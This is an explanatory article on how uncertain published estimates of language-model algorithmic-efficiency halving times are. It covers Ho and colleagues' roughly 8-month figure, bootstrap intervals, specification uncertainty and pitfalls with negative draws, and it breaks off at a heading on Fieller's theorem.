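# How uncertain are AI efficiency halving times? Confidence intervals and the choice of statistical model

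## Compute halving times and the published range of estimates

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence means finding ways to train a system to the same ability with less computation. Training a language model, a program that learns to predict text, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total is the training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Better model designs and better procedures for adjusting the model as it learns both reduce the compute needed for a given result. *AI software progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, also counts better training data as algorithmic progress.

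A halving time is the time in which such improvements halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If a result took 10^22 FLOP in January and half of that in September, the halving time is 8 months. Compute is easily confused with cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on large language models, compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with a recent model that cost about $73 to train and matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Cost halved roughly every nine months over those seven years, but part of the saving came from cheaper chips.

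The best-known estimate of a halving time for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), written mainly by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT. The paper uses over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given result fell. It covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out the tuning that follows.

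They measured performance by loss, the average prediction error per token (a word or piece of a word). At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 50 has a loss of ln 50, about 3.9. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the same model has a perplexity of 50, as if it were guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. The test texts, or benchmarks, were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both built from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank.

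To turn losses into compute, researchers need a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss L from the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens D. Ho and colleagues began with one that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the other two terms shrink. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%. An error of that size in a measured loss therefore corresponds to a factor of two in compute.

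Ho and colleagues then also let loss fall with publication date at fixed N and D, and interpret that fall as algorithmic progress. A specification is a complete choice of formula, variables, data and fitting rule. For example, one specification gives each benchmark its own A and B but uses the same exponents for all benchmarks, while another also lets the exponents differ by benchmark.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the reference year's has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also grew 2.8-fold a year, as an 8-month halving time implies, effective compute would grow 14-fold a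 year.

### Two intervals around the same 8 months

A confidence interval is a range calculated around an estimate. A pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters and finds 52% support can report a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%. The 95% means that if the poll were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure, provided the pollster's assumptions about the sample hold.

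Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 8 months in their March 2024 preprint, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they kept the 8-month estimate but gave a 90% confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months.

The published version kept the preprint's central figure, but its interval is more than twice as wide, at 20 months against 9. The change is larger than those widths suggest, because the published interval is 90% and the preprint's is 95%, and a 90% interval is narrower when the data and method are the same. The interval widened mostly because the published headline pools many specifications, while the preprint's came from one.

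The percentage labels are a little unreliable. In the body of the published version, Ho and colleagues report a pooled median of 7.5 months with a range of 1.7 to 22.5 months, which they label 95%. The abstract evidently rounds this range to 2 to 22 months but calls it a 90% interval. A footnote gives 0.9 to 24.6 months for the pooled estimate without stating a level. Most likely, the footnote gives the 95% range and the abstract's 90% label is correct.

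Epoch AI's publications give different intervals for the halving time. On 21 May 2026, its web page about the paper still gave the preprint's 5 to 14 months and did not mention 2 to 22. Three months earlier, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, had used the wider range in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay. He expressed it as a gain of 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 times.

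### From months to yearly gains

With a halving time of T months, efficiency doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) annually. A gain of g times a year corresponds to a halving time of 12/log2(g) months, so a gain of 3 times a year is a halving time of 7.6 months.

| Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the same result takes a thousandth of the compute | Place in the two headlines |
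|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64× | 1.7 years | fast end, published version |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 4.2 years | fast end, preprint |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 6.6 years | central estimate, both |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 11.6 years | slow end, preprint |
| 22 months | 1.5× | 18.3 years | slow end, published version |

The yearly efficiency gain is more sensitive to changes in short halving times than in long ones. Moving the slow end of the range from 14 to 22 months lowers the yearly gain from 1.8 to 1.5 times, while moving the fast end from 5 to 2 months raises it from 5.3 to 64 times. Rounding also matters at the fast end, where the unrounded 1.7 months gives a gain of about 133 times a year, about double the gain at 2 months.

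Suppose that a training run uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days. With a halving time of 22 months, getting the same result three years later takes about 320,000 chip-days, which is still a job for a large company. With a halving time of 8 months, it takes about 44,000. With 2 months, it takes fewer than four, or roughly one machine running over a weekend. In his essay, Ho writes that this matters for policy because the faster compute requirements fall, the sooner people with very little hardware could build a dangerous capability that only the richest developers can build at first.

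The ends of the interval also disagree about what has driven AI forward. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their central estimate over 2014 to 2023 and got an algorithmic gain of about 22,000 times. Physical compute, which had doubled roughly every 6 months, grew about a million-fold in the same period, and so they concluded that scale had contributed more. Run the same nine years at 22 months and algorithms contribute a factor of 30, a minor matter beside the million. Run them at 2 months and the factor is about 2 × 10^16, and scale becomes the minor matter. Algorithms overtake physical compute in this calculation wherever the halving time drops below 6 months, and both headline intervals include such values. (A separate decomposition in the paper gives scale 60 to 95% of the credit, but the comparisons of individual models behind it rest on point estimates, which its authors offer as illustration.)

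The paper that reports the 2-month end of the range calls such extremely fast values a reason for scepticism, and says in a footnote that it includes them for transparency. No pair of models in its data shows a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, and it reports no compelling evidence that very small training runs can match very large ones by adopting every modern technique. Some improvements help only at large scale, and the benefits of others fade there. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which uses other data, suggests a rate near the fast end. It equates 60× per year with a 2-month halving time, for models that catch up with a level of capability others have already reached.

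Forecasters mostly use estimates from the middle of the range. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives Epoch's result as a 3-fold efficiency gain per year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes that fed into the timelines forecast of the AI 2027 scenario, gives 2.5 to 2.8. Those two numbers are conversions of "8 to 9 months", the rounded average in the preprint, and not the bounds of an uncertainty range.

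### Sampling uncertainty and specification uncertainty

Two quite different things could make the 8 months wrong, and an ordinary confidence interval covers only one of them.

Sampling uncertainty arises because researchers might have collected a different set of models. Ho and colleagues found more than 400 language models with scores on their three benchmarks but could use only about 60% of them, because the fit requires each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size. The fitted halving time would have been somewhat different if a few more laboratories had published their parameter counts, or if the team had found a few more papers from before 2017, when the data are thin. The standard way to estimate this uncertainty is to refit the formula on many random resamples of the data and see how much the halving time varies. More data of the same kind would narrow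 the resulting interval.

Specification uncertainty arises because researchers might have fitted a different reasonable formula to the same models. Suppose, as an invented example, that over four years the loss of leading models falls by 10% while their physical training compute grows fourfold. If one analyst's formula has loss falling as compute to the power −0.05, the 10% fall is equivalent to 8.2 times the compute. Bigger training runs account for a factor of 4, which leaves a factor of about 2 for algorithms and a halving time of 46 months. If another analyst's formula, fitted to the same data, has an exponent of −0.04, the same fall is equivalent to 13.9 times the compute, which leaves a factor of 3.5 for algorithms and a halving time of 27 months. Even if each analyst added thousands more models and reported a very narrow interval, the two intervals might not overlap.

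In the published version, the specification that Ho and colleagues prefer, with separate constants for each benchmark and shared exponents, gives a median of 6.1 months and a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The upper end is 3.4 times the lower. When they pool the estimates from their various statistical model structures, the range becomes 1.7 to 22.5 months and the ratio rises to 13. Most of the width of the published headline range therefore comes from differences among these structures rather than from which AI models happened to be in the dataset.

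Epoch AI's web page lists this among its limitations, citing "substantial uncertainty about the most appropriate way to model algorithmic progress" and a wide range of values across the dozens of models tried. The range of 5 to 14 months at the top of the same page does not include that uncertainty. It reflects the error of only one formula, so the full range of plausible answers is wider.

Pooling covers only the formulas that researchers tried, and these can share a mistake. In his February essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes one such mistake in his own paper. The formula assumes that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so that every laboratory is equally good at any given moment, which he calls "clearly false". He reports an argument by Parker Whitfill, another researcher, that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as 9 times slower, and calls it potentially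 devastating. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and argues that the 8-month figure is mostly an artifact of the method.

Ho also gathered the other published estimates for pre-training. With their error bars, they range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, which corresponds to halving times from a little over seven years down to about six weeks. He attributes the width of this range first to scarce data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks saturate before they can record a long trend, and then to the assumptions that each method adds. He still sees a decent case for "several times per year", partly because different approaches all point to rapid gains, although he says they mostly share similar weaknesses. His own best guess, which also counts the training that follows pre-training, is around 10 times a year, with an 80% range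 of 2 to 50 times, and he does not think the evidence supports stating any particular number with confidence.

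## How a halving time is calculated from language model results

Ho and colleagues calculated the 8-month estimate from a table with one row per language model. They fitted a formula to the rows and converted the fitted coefficients into months.

### The dataset

To fill the table, the team searched papers for models with a perplexity score on any of the three benchmarks and found about 410 in 226 papers. They also tested 25 models themselves with open-source evaluation software. They chose these benchmarks because researchers have used them for many years, so old and new models have scores on the same texts. The two WikiText benchmarks share a test text but differ in their training text and vocabulary.

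The usable data contain 103 transformers, a design introduced in 2017 that today's leading language models use. The other 127 models are mostly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time while keeping a running memory. Training compute varies by more than eight orders of magnitude across the dataset. Where a paper gave no parameter count, the team took it from an earlier model that the paper followed, looked for it in other papers, or calculated it from the number and size of the network's layers.

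Ho and colleagues expected some kinds of model to scale differently from the rest, so they excluded models that look up stored text while predicting, keep a cache of recent text, were shrunk after training, were designed by an automated search, or were trained on another model's outputs. Training on another model's outputs, for example, partly replaces the parameters and data that a model would otherwise need.

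Papers often report many models. The paper on OPT, a family of transformers from Meta, supplied 14. Models from one paper tend to share code, data and methods, so they carry much less information than the same number of models from separate teams, and treating them as independent would make the halving time look more certain than it is. The team therefore kept at most three models per paper in the main analysis. When collecting the data, they had already added further models from the same paper only if they differed clearly in benchmark, size or algorithm, and in papers with ten or more models they had favoured those with the lowest perplexity.

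The main fit used somewhere between about 180 and 231 models, but the paper's counts are inconsistent. An appendix gives 370 models with all the necessary information, while the main text gives about 231. According to the main text, the limit of three models per paper then removed about 50 more, which would leave roughly 180, but another appendix puts the number removed at about 35. After preprocessing, the paper counts 103 transformers and 127 other models, or 230 in total.

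### Adding a time trend to the scaling law

The formula starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The parameter term, A/N^α, is the error due to the model's limited size, and the data term, B/D^β, is the error due to its limited training data. In this form, the law doesn't account for algorithmic progress, because it predicts the same loss for any two models with the same N and D, even if one dates from 2013 and the other from 2023.

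Ho and colleagues added progress by replacing N and D with effective values that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date as a decimal year, and Y₀ is a reference date. The growth rates g_N and g_D describe how quickly better algorithms increase the effective number of parameters and training tokens, respectively. If g_D were 0.9 per year, a model trained on 1 billion tokens three years after the reference date would have the same data term as a reference-date model trained on about 15 billion tokens, because e^(0.9 × 3) is about 14.9. Both rates are constant, so the formula can only represent steady exponential progress.

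Putting the effective values into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

Here α_param and β_data are the scaling exponents α and β. The coefficient α_year is the rate at which the parameter term shrinks each year when N stays the same, and β_year is the rate at which the data term shrinks when D stays the same. Raising N_eff to the power α_param multiplies its growth rate by α_param, so α_year = α_param × g_N. Likewise, β_year = β_data × g_D.

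The version that the team actually fitted has the same content in a form that is easier for a computer to handle:

L = exp[a − α_year × (Y − Y₀) − α_param × ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β_data × ln(D/D₀)]

N₀ and D₀ are the smallest values of N and D in the dataset, and they only set the units. The constants a and b replace A and B. The preferred model has a separate a and b for each benchmark and four shared coefficients, so there are ten numbers to estimate. E no longer appears because Ho and colleagues set it to zero after finding that their data contained too little information to estimate it reliably.

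Fitting means finding the ten numbers that minimize the average squared difference between predicted and recorded losses. The team also added a small penalty on the size of the coefficients, which pushes those that contribute little towards zero.

The fitted formula predicts loss well overall but imprecisely for any single language model. When Ho and colleagues predicted the loss of language models that they had left out of the fit, the preprint's preferred statistical model accounted for about 91% of the variation, with a mean squared error of 0.0486. The typical error is therefore about 0.22 in loss. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which is about 0.105 in loss. The prediction for a single language model can be off by about two years of progress, so the trend is visible only across many models.

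### From coefficients to months

The halving time for data, T_D, is the time in which algorithmic progress halves the number of tokens needed to keep the data term the same. That is also the time in which D_eff doubles while D stays fixed, so e^(g_D × T_D) = 2. Taking logarithms and writing g_D as β_year/β_data gives

T_D = (β_data/β_year) × ln 2

The same steps for parameters give

T_N = (α_param/α_year) × ln 2

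The team then combined the two. Training compute C is about 6ND, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If algorithms become twice as efficient with parameters and three times as efficient with data, effective compute grows sixfold. Multiplying factors means adding growth rates, so g_C = g_N + g_D. A halving time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, and so the combined halving time is

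T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

T_C is shorter than either of its component halving times when both are positive. For example, two halving times of 16 months combine to 8 months.

The preprint gives point estimates for all four coefficients, which come from a single fit to the data. The scaling exponent for parameters, α_param, is 0.068 and α_year is 0.004, so

T_N = (0.068/0.004) × 0.693 = 11.8 years

For data, β_data is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036, so

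T_D = (0.040/0.036) × 0.693 = 0.77 years, or 9.2 months

The growth rates are 0.059 a year for parameters and 0.9 a year for data. They add up to 0.959, and dividing ln 2 by that gives a combined halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The preprint's figure for this specification is 8.4 months. It is the median over many resamples of the data (the bootstrap), so it can differ from the result of a single fit.

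| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| α_param | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| α_year | 0.004 | within 0.001 of zero |
| β_data | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| β_year | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| Halving time for data alone | 9.2 months | 6.6 months |
| Combined halving time from the coefficients | 8.7 months | 6.5 to 6.6 months |
| Bootstrap median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |

### A ratio of small numbers

Each half of the calculation divides one small estimated number by another. With β_data at 0.040, doubling the training set shrinks the data term by 2.7%. With β_year at 0.036, a year of algorithmic progress at the same training set size shrinks it by 3.5%. A year of progress is therefore worth about 1.3 doublings of data, which gives the halving time of 9.2 months.

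Small errors in either number can therefore change the halving time considerably. With everything else fixed, lowering β_year from 0.036 to 0.026 lengthens the combined halving time from 8.7 to 11.7 months, and raising β_year to 0.046 shortens it to 6.9 months. The preprint rounds its coefficients to three decimal places, and the unrounded values could give anything from 8.4 to 9.0 months.

The published version contains an example of this sensitivity. After Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected the errors they found, the preferred model's median halving time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months. Most of the change in the point estimates came from one scaling exponent, β_data, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030. Changing only that value in the preprint's calculation shortens the halving time from 8.7 to 6.6 months. The team describes the change between versions as well within the uncertainty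 they had already reported.

Data efficiency supplies 94% of the combined growth rate in the preprint's point estimates, and practically all of it in the published version. The team also compared pairs of models, dividing the fall in perplexity among larger N, larger D and better use of each, and again found that data efficiency contributed more than parameter efficiency. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, OpenAI's large transformer, the preprint attributes 16.8% of the fall to data efficiency and 2.1% to parameter efficiency. The published version drops parameter efficiency from this breakdown because its share is almost always 0%.

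In the preprint, the 95% intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero, so the data do not firmly establish either trend, and the split between them is much less certain than the combined rate. The estimates therefore do not show that researchers learned to use data better but made no progress with parameters. β_year also reflects more than algorithms. If a laboratory trains on better-chosen text, its model reaches a lower loss from the same number of tokens, and β_year is the only term in the formula that can account for this. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better data from better use of data, so their halving time covers both.

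### Checking the result by optimal scaling

Adding the two growth rates gives the growth of N_eff × D_eff. That product could double without doing as much for the loss as a doubling of physical compute would. A model whose error comes mostly from having too few parameters, for instance, gains little from using its data more efficiently. Ho and colleagues saw that their closed-form calculation did not guarantee a good balance between effective parameters and effective data, and so they calculated the halving time again with a numerical procedure:

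1. Take a compute budget C and find the N and D that give the lowest loss, subject to 6ND = C.
2. Double the budget to 2C, find the best N and D again, and note the new, lower loss.
3. Go back to the original N and D, hold them fixed, and move the publication date forward until the predicted loss has fallen to the level found in step 2.

The time that passes in step 3 is the halving time, because over that period algorithmic progress lowers the loss as much as doubling the compute would.

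According to the preprint's point estimates, the data term makes up 63% of the loss and the parameter term 37% at the best balance for any budget. When the budget doubles, the best split increases N by 29% and D by 55%, which lowers the loss by 1.7%. Algorithmic progress lowers the loss at that point by about 2.4% a year, so it takes 8.7 months to match the doubling.

In the preprint, the numerical procedure gave a median halving time of 8.6 months over many resamples, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.5 months. The closed-form calculation gave 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the published version, Ho and colleagues report a median of 6.1 months and a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months from both methods.

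This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods are almost the same calculation. At the best balance, an extra 1% of compute lowers the loss by the same amount whether it goes to parameters or to data, which requires

α_param × (parameter term) = β_data × (data term)

Under that condition, for small changes, the time needed to match a doubling of compute is ln 2/(α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data), the same as the closed-form T_C. The check therefore shows that adding growth rates is legitimate for a well-balanced model. It would not reveal an error in the formula or the fitted coefficients, because both methods use the same ones.

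With the preprint's coefficients, doubling compute lowers loss by 1.7%, so an error of under 2% in measured loss is equivalent to a factor of two in compute. Ho and colleagues describe loss as falling roughly as compute to the power −1/20, which would mean a fall of 3.4% per doubling and leave room for a larger measurement error. But that exponent lies between the fitted exponents for parameters (−0.068) and data (−0.040), each of which describes what happens when only that input doubles. A doubled compute budget has to cover increases in both inputs, so neither of them doubles.

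Real models are often far from the best balance of parameters and training tokens, and the ratio between the two varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the dataset. If the two terms each make up half of a model's loss and its developer spends a doubled compute budget entirely on parameters, the preprint's coefficients imply that the loss falls by 2.3%. Algorithmic progress takes about 14 months to produce the same reduction. The 8-month halving time applies to a developer who divides compute well, and progress could be noticeably slower for someone with a badly balanced model.

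Some of the other specifications still require the numerical procedure. In two of them, the scaling exponents change over time, so effective parameters and effective data no longer grow at a constant rate and the closed-form expression does not apply directly. Unlike the closed form, the procedure cannot produce a negative halving time, even from a resample in which models became less efficient, because step 3 searches only forward in time.

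## Bootstrap confidence intervals for a halving time

The preprint's coefficients gave a combined halving time of 8.7 months, but a single fit gives no confidence interval for it. An exact formula for the error would be awkward to derive, because the halving time is calculated from four fitted coefficients using two divisions and a sum. Ho and colleagues instead used the bootstrap, which uses repeated random sampling to estimate how much a result would have varied with a different set of language models.

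### Resampling the language models

Ideally, the team would collect a hundred other datasets of language models, fit the formula to each, and see how far the halving times spread. No such datasets exist, so the bootstrap uses the one dataset as a substitute for the population it came from:

1. Draw language models at random from the dataset until the new sample is as large as the original. Put each one back after drawing it, so that it can come up again.
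2. Refit the formula to the new sample.
3. Convert the fitted coefficients into a halving time.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 100 halving times.
5. Sort the 100 values. The middle one is the median, and percentiles near the two ends give the interval.

With about 230 language models, each resample leaves out around 37% of them and includes some of the others two or three times. If a few unusual models largely determine the fitted trend, resamples without them give a different halving time, which widens the interval.

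Each refit estimates all the coefficients together, so the interval also reflects the correlation between their errors, which matters a great deal here. In the preprint, α_year is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.021, and β_year is 0.036 with a standard error of 0.023. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so each trend on its own is compatible with zero. If the two errors were independent, the combined growth in efficiency would be about 1.4 doublings a year with a standard error of at least 0.94, and the data would be compatible with no progress.

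The bootstrap interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to growth of 0.84 to 2.7 doublings a year, which implies a standard error of roughly half that size. The error is smaller because resamples with a high α_year tend to have a low β_year, and vice versa. When a refit attributes less progress to parameters, it attributes more to data, so the errors largely cancel in the sum. Ho and colleagues can therefore report a bounded interval for the combined halving time even though neither of its components has one.

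### Bounds that depend on two or three draws

A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the draws fall. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it leaves out about five of 100 draws at each end. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th and leaves out two or three at each end.

In the published version, Ho and colleagues report a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months for the preferred model, along with 95% bounds. The upper 95% bound is 14.8 months throughout, but the lower bound is 2.4 months in a footnote and 2.6 in a table. They do not explain the difference, but a bound that depends on two or three bootstrap draws can easily move that far. This small difference matters because a halving time of 2.4 months means a 32-fold gain in efficiency per year, while 2.6 months means about a 25-fold gain.

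The third-smallest of 100 draws is a natural estimate of the 2.5th percentile, but it is a rough one. Nine times out of ten, it falls somewhere between the 0.8th and 6.2th percentiles of the underlying distribution. If the logarithms of the halving times followed a normal distribution with the published median and 90% bounds, the 2.5th percentile would be 2.9 months, but the third-smallest of 100 draws would usually fall between 2.5 and 3.4 months. With 1,000 draws, the 25th-smallest would usually fall between the 1.7th and 3.4th percentiles.

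This error comes from the simulation, not from the number of language models in the dataset, so more draws would reduce it. They would take little computing, since the team ran its fits in Google Colab notebooks, a free browser-based service. The team used 1,000 draws for a plot of α_year against β_year, but only 100 for the halving time intervals.

The 95% bounds also allow a fair comparison with the preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. After the team corrected its data, the upper bound moved by only half a month, while the lower bound fell from 4.5 to about 2.5 months.

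### Several language models from one paper

The bootstrap in step 1 draws each language model separately, even though models from one paper have much in common. For example, if the OPT team's test procedure gave scores that were slightly too good, all 14 OPT models would lie below the fitted curve.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of m models from one paper have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of those m errors is as precise as an average over

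m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Ho and colleagues estimate ρ at about 0.45. The 14 OPT models are then worth about 2.0 independent ones, and three models from one paper are worth about 1.6. However many models a paper contributes, they can never be worth more than 2.2.

This supports the cap of three models per paper. The cap discards 11 OPT models, but they all come from one paper, so they provide almost no information about how loss changes with date. The cap may discard more information about the scaling exponents, because models of different sizes from one team show how loss falls with size when everything else stays the same.

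The cap does not remove the dependence entirely. Without it, fewer than one resample in a million would leave out the OPT paper. With it, a resample of 230 individual models still leaves out a paper with three models only about 5% of the time, whereas resampling whole papers would leave out any given paper about 37% of the time. The resamples therefore understate how different the dataset could have looked if the team had not found certain papers, and the capped interval is probably still a little too narrow.

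As a second remedy, Ho and colleagues kept all the models and estimated the correlation as part of the fit. They assumed that errors from different papers are independent and that any two errors from the same paper have the same correlation ρ. They then chose the coefficients and ρ together to make the observed errors as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. For the standardized errors ε of all the models, the fit minimizes, apart from terms for the overall size of the errors,

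½ × log det P + ½ × εᵀP⁻¹ε

P is a correlation matrix with 1 on the diagonal, ρ for two models from the same paper and 0 for all other pairs. Without the first term, the fitted ρ would be whatever value minimizes the second term.

Two models from one paper show the effect of the second term. Suppose both have losses one standard deviation above the fitted curve. If their errors were independent, εᵀP⁻¹ε would be 2. With a ρ of 0.45 it is 2/(1 + 0.45), or about 1.4, because the two misses probably share a cause. If one model is instead one standard deviation below the curve, the value is 2/(1 − 0.45), or about 3.6, because models from the same team should have similar errors. The fit is therefore penalized less for missing all of a paper's models by the same amount than for getting the differences between them wrong.

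The team bootstrapped this fit 100 times "based on clustering", which usually means resampling whole papers. The table compares the results with those from the cap.

| Version | Treatment of papers | Median halving time | Interval | Yearly gain at the fast end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Cap of three models | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 6.3× |
| Preprint | Likelihood with correlation | 8.1 months | 2.9 to 13.8 months (95%) | 18× |
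| Published | Cap of three models | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 12× |
| Published | Likelihood with correlation | 4.5 months | 1.5 to 9.9 months (90%) | 256× |

Ho and colleagues describe the likelihood results as consistent with their main estimates. The intervals do overlap heavily, but intervals this wide would overlap even if the two treatments disagreed considerably. In the published version, switching treatments moves the median from 6.1 to 4.5 months and raises the yearly gain from 3.9-fold to 6.3-fold. In both versions, using the likelihood moves the fast end of the interval much further than the slow end.

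They also write that a ρ of 0.45 suggests that the correlation "is not very strong". That may be fair for a paper with two models, but it is hard to accept for one whose 14 models provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

The likelihood fits also show how unstable the individual coefficients are. In the preprint, parameter efficiency accounts for about 40% of the combined growth in the likelihood fit, compared with 6% in the main fit. In the published version, α_year is −0.052, meaning that newer models use their parameters less efficiently, but β_year is large enough to outweigh it. The published coefficients give a halving time of about 3.2 months, well below the bootstrap median of 4.5 months.

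### When efficiency growth could be zero

If efficiency grows by g doublings a year, the halving time is 12/g months. Statistical errors are usually easier to describe for g, and taking the reciprocal distorts them.

Suppose g is 1.5 doublings a year, which gives a halving time of 8 months, and its standard error is 0.35. The 95% interval for g is 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.35, or 0.81 to 2.19. Converting each end gives a halving time of 5.5 to 14.7 months. The interval for g is symmetrical, but the one for the halving time extends 2.5 months below the estimate and 6.7 months above it. This is close to the preprint's headline interval of 5 to 14 months.

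Now suppose the standard error is 0.8, so the interval for g runs from −0.07 to 3.07. The upper end converts to a halving time of 3.9 months. As g approaches zero, the halving time grows without limit, and at zero there is no halving time because the compute requirement never falls. The correct 95% interval is therefore "3.9 months or longer". The interval for g also leaves a slight possibility that models became less efficient. At −0.07 doublings a year, the compute needed for a given result would double about every 15 years.

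A bootstrap resample with a negative g gives a negative halving time, which ends up in the wrong place when the draws are sorted. For example, if five draws of g are 3, 2, 1, 0.2 and −0.5 doublings a year, the halving times are 4, 6, 12, 60 and −24 months. The last draw belongs at the slow end, beyond 60 months, because models in that resample got worse. Sorting the halving times numerically puts it first, next to the fastest draw. This also shifts the median from 12 months, the halving time at the middle growth rate, to 6 months.

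If every draw of g is positive, sorting by halving time reverses the order from sorting by growth rate, so both ways of computing percentiles give the same interval. When some draws are negative, the two orders are no longer exact reverses, and the intervals can differ. The table shows the result for a very large number of draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 doublings a year and a standard error of 0.8. About 3% of these draws are negative.

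| Level | Percentiles of halving times | Percentiles of growth rates, then converted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −22 to 54 months | 3.9 months to no upper bound |
| 90% | 3.8 to 32 months | 4.3 to 65 months |

The 95% interval in the first column includes negative values, so a reader would notice a problem. The 90% interval has no negative values and looks ordinary, but its upper end is half what it should be. The negative draws belong at the slow end of the distribution but have moved to the fast end, which shifts every percentile and makes both ends of the interval too fast.

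The remedy is to compute the percentiles on the growth rates and convert only the final bounds into months. If the lower bound for growth is zero or negative, the halving time has no upper bound, and this should be reported. Averages have a similar problem. Growth rates of 1 and 2 doublings a year average 1.5, which gives a halving time of 8 months, but the separate halving times of 12 and 6 months average 9. The median avoids this problem if none of the growth rate draws are negative.

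For the preferred model on the full dataset, draws with a negative halving time can have only a small effect. The preprint's lower 95% bound could not have been 4.5 months if more than two or three of its 100 draws had been negative, because those draws would have been at the bottom of the sorted list. Ho and colleagues also plotted the pairs of α_year and β_year from 1,000 draws, and α_year + β_year was positive in 95.2% of them (94.9% in the published version).

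The remaining 5% include some draws in which models still improved. Efficiency growth depends on α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data, which gives more weight to β_year because β_data is the smaller exponent. A draw with an α_year of −0.05 and a β_year of 0.04 has a negative sum, but with the preprint's exponents it still gives a halving time of about 31 months. The plot therefore doesn't show exactly how many halving times were negative. The team published its code and data, so anyone could find out by recomputing the intervals from growth rates.

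The numerical check by optimal scaling does not solve the problem, because it searches only forward in time. If predicted loss rises with time in a resample, the closest match is at the starting date, so the procedure should return a halving time of about zero. Worsening models would then appear to be improving almost infinitely fast.

### Language models without transformers

Negative draws did cause a serious problem when Ho and colleagues left the transformers out. They had estimated in the preprint that the switch to transformers was worth about 7 times the compute, or nearly two years of progress. To find out how fast efficiency had improved without it, they refitted the formula to the 127 of the 230 models that were not transformers.

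The preprint reports a halving time of 8.8 months (95% interval −30.6 to 34.8 months) for this subset, close to the 8.4 months for the full dataset. The team calls the estimates extremely noisy and the result no longer statistically significant. That conclusion is right, but the interval misrepresents the uncertainty because it includes a halving time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, and excludes an infinitely long one, which would mean no progress.

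The problem is clearer in growth rates, where a halving time of 34.8 months is growth of 0.34 doublings a year and one of −30.6 months is a decline of 0.39 doublings a year. Halving times between −30.6 and 34.8 months therefore cover growth faster than 0.34 doublings a year and decline faster than 0.39, but leave out everything in between, including no change. Taken literally, the interval would mean that efficiency changed quickly in one direction or the other, and that slow change is the least likely possibility.

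The halving time has no upper bound at the 95% level. The published 2.5th percentile is −30.6 months, so at least 2.5% of the draws were negative. When the draws are sorted by growth rate instead of halving time, the 2.5th percentile of the growth rate is therefore at or below zero. The lower bound on the halving time cannot be recovered, because it depends on how many other draws were negative.

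The published version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months for the same subset, without a median. A reader who noticed only the upper figure might think that non-transformers had a halving time of at most 8 months. In fact, at least 5% of the draws were negative, so the halving time again has no upper bound, this time at the 90% level. (A negative bound also appears in the published version under one alternative definition of training data.)

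The 8.8-month estimate is weak evidence that progress without transformers was as fast as progress overall, because the non-transformer data are compatible with both that rate and no progress at all.

### Fieller's theorem

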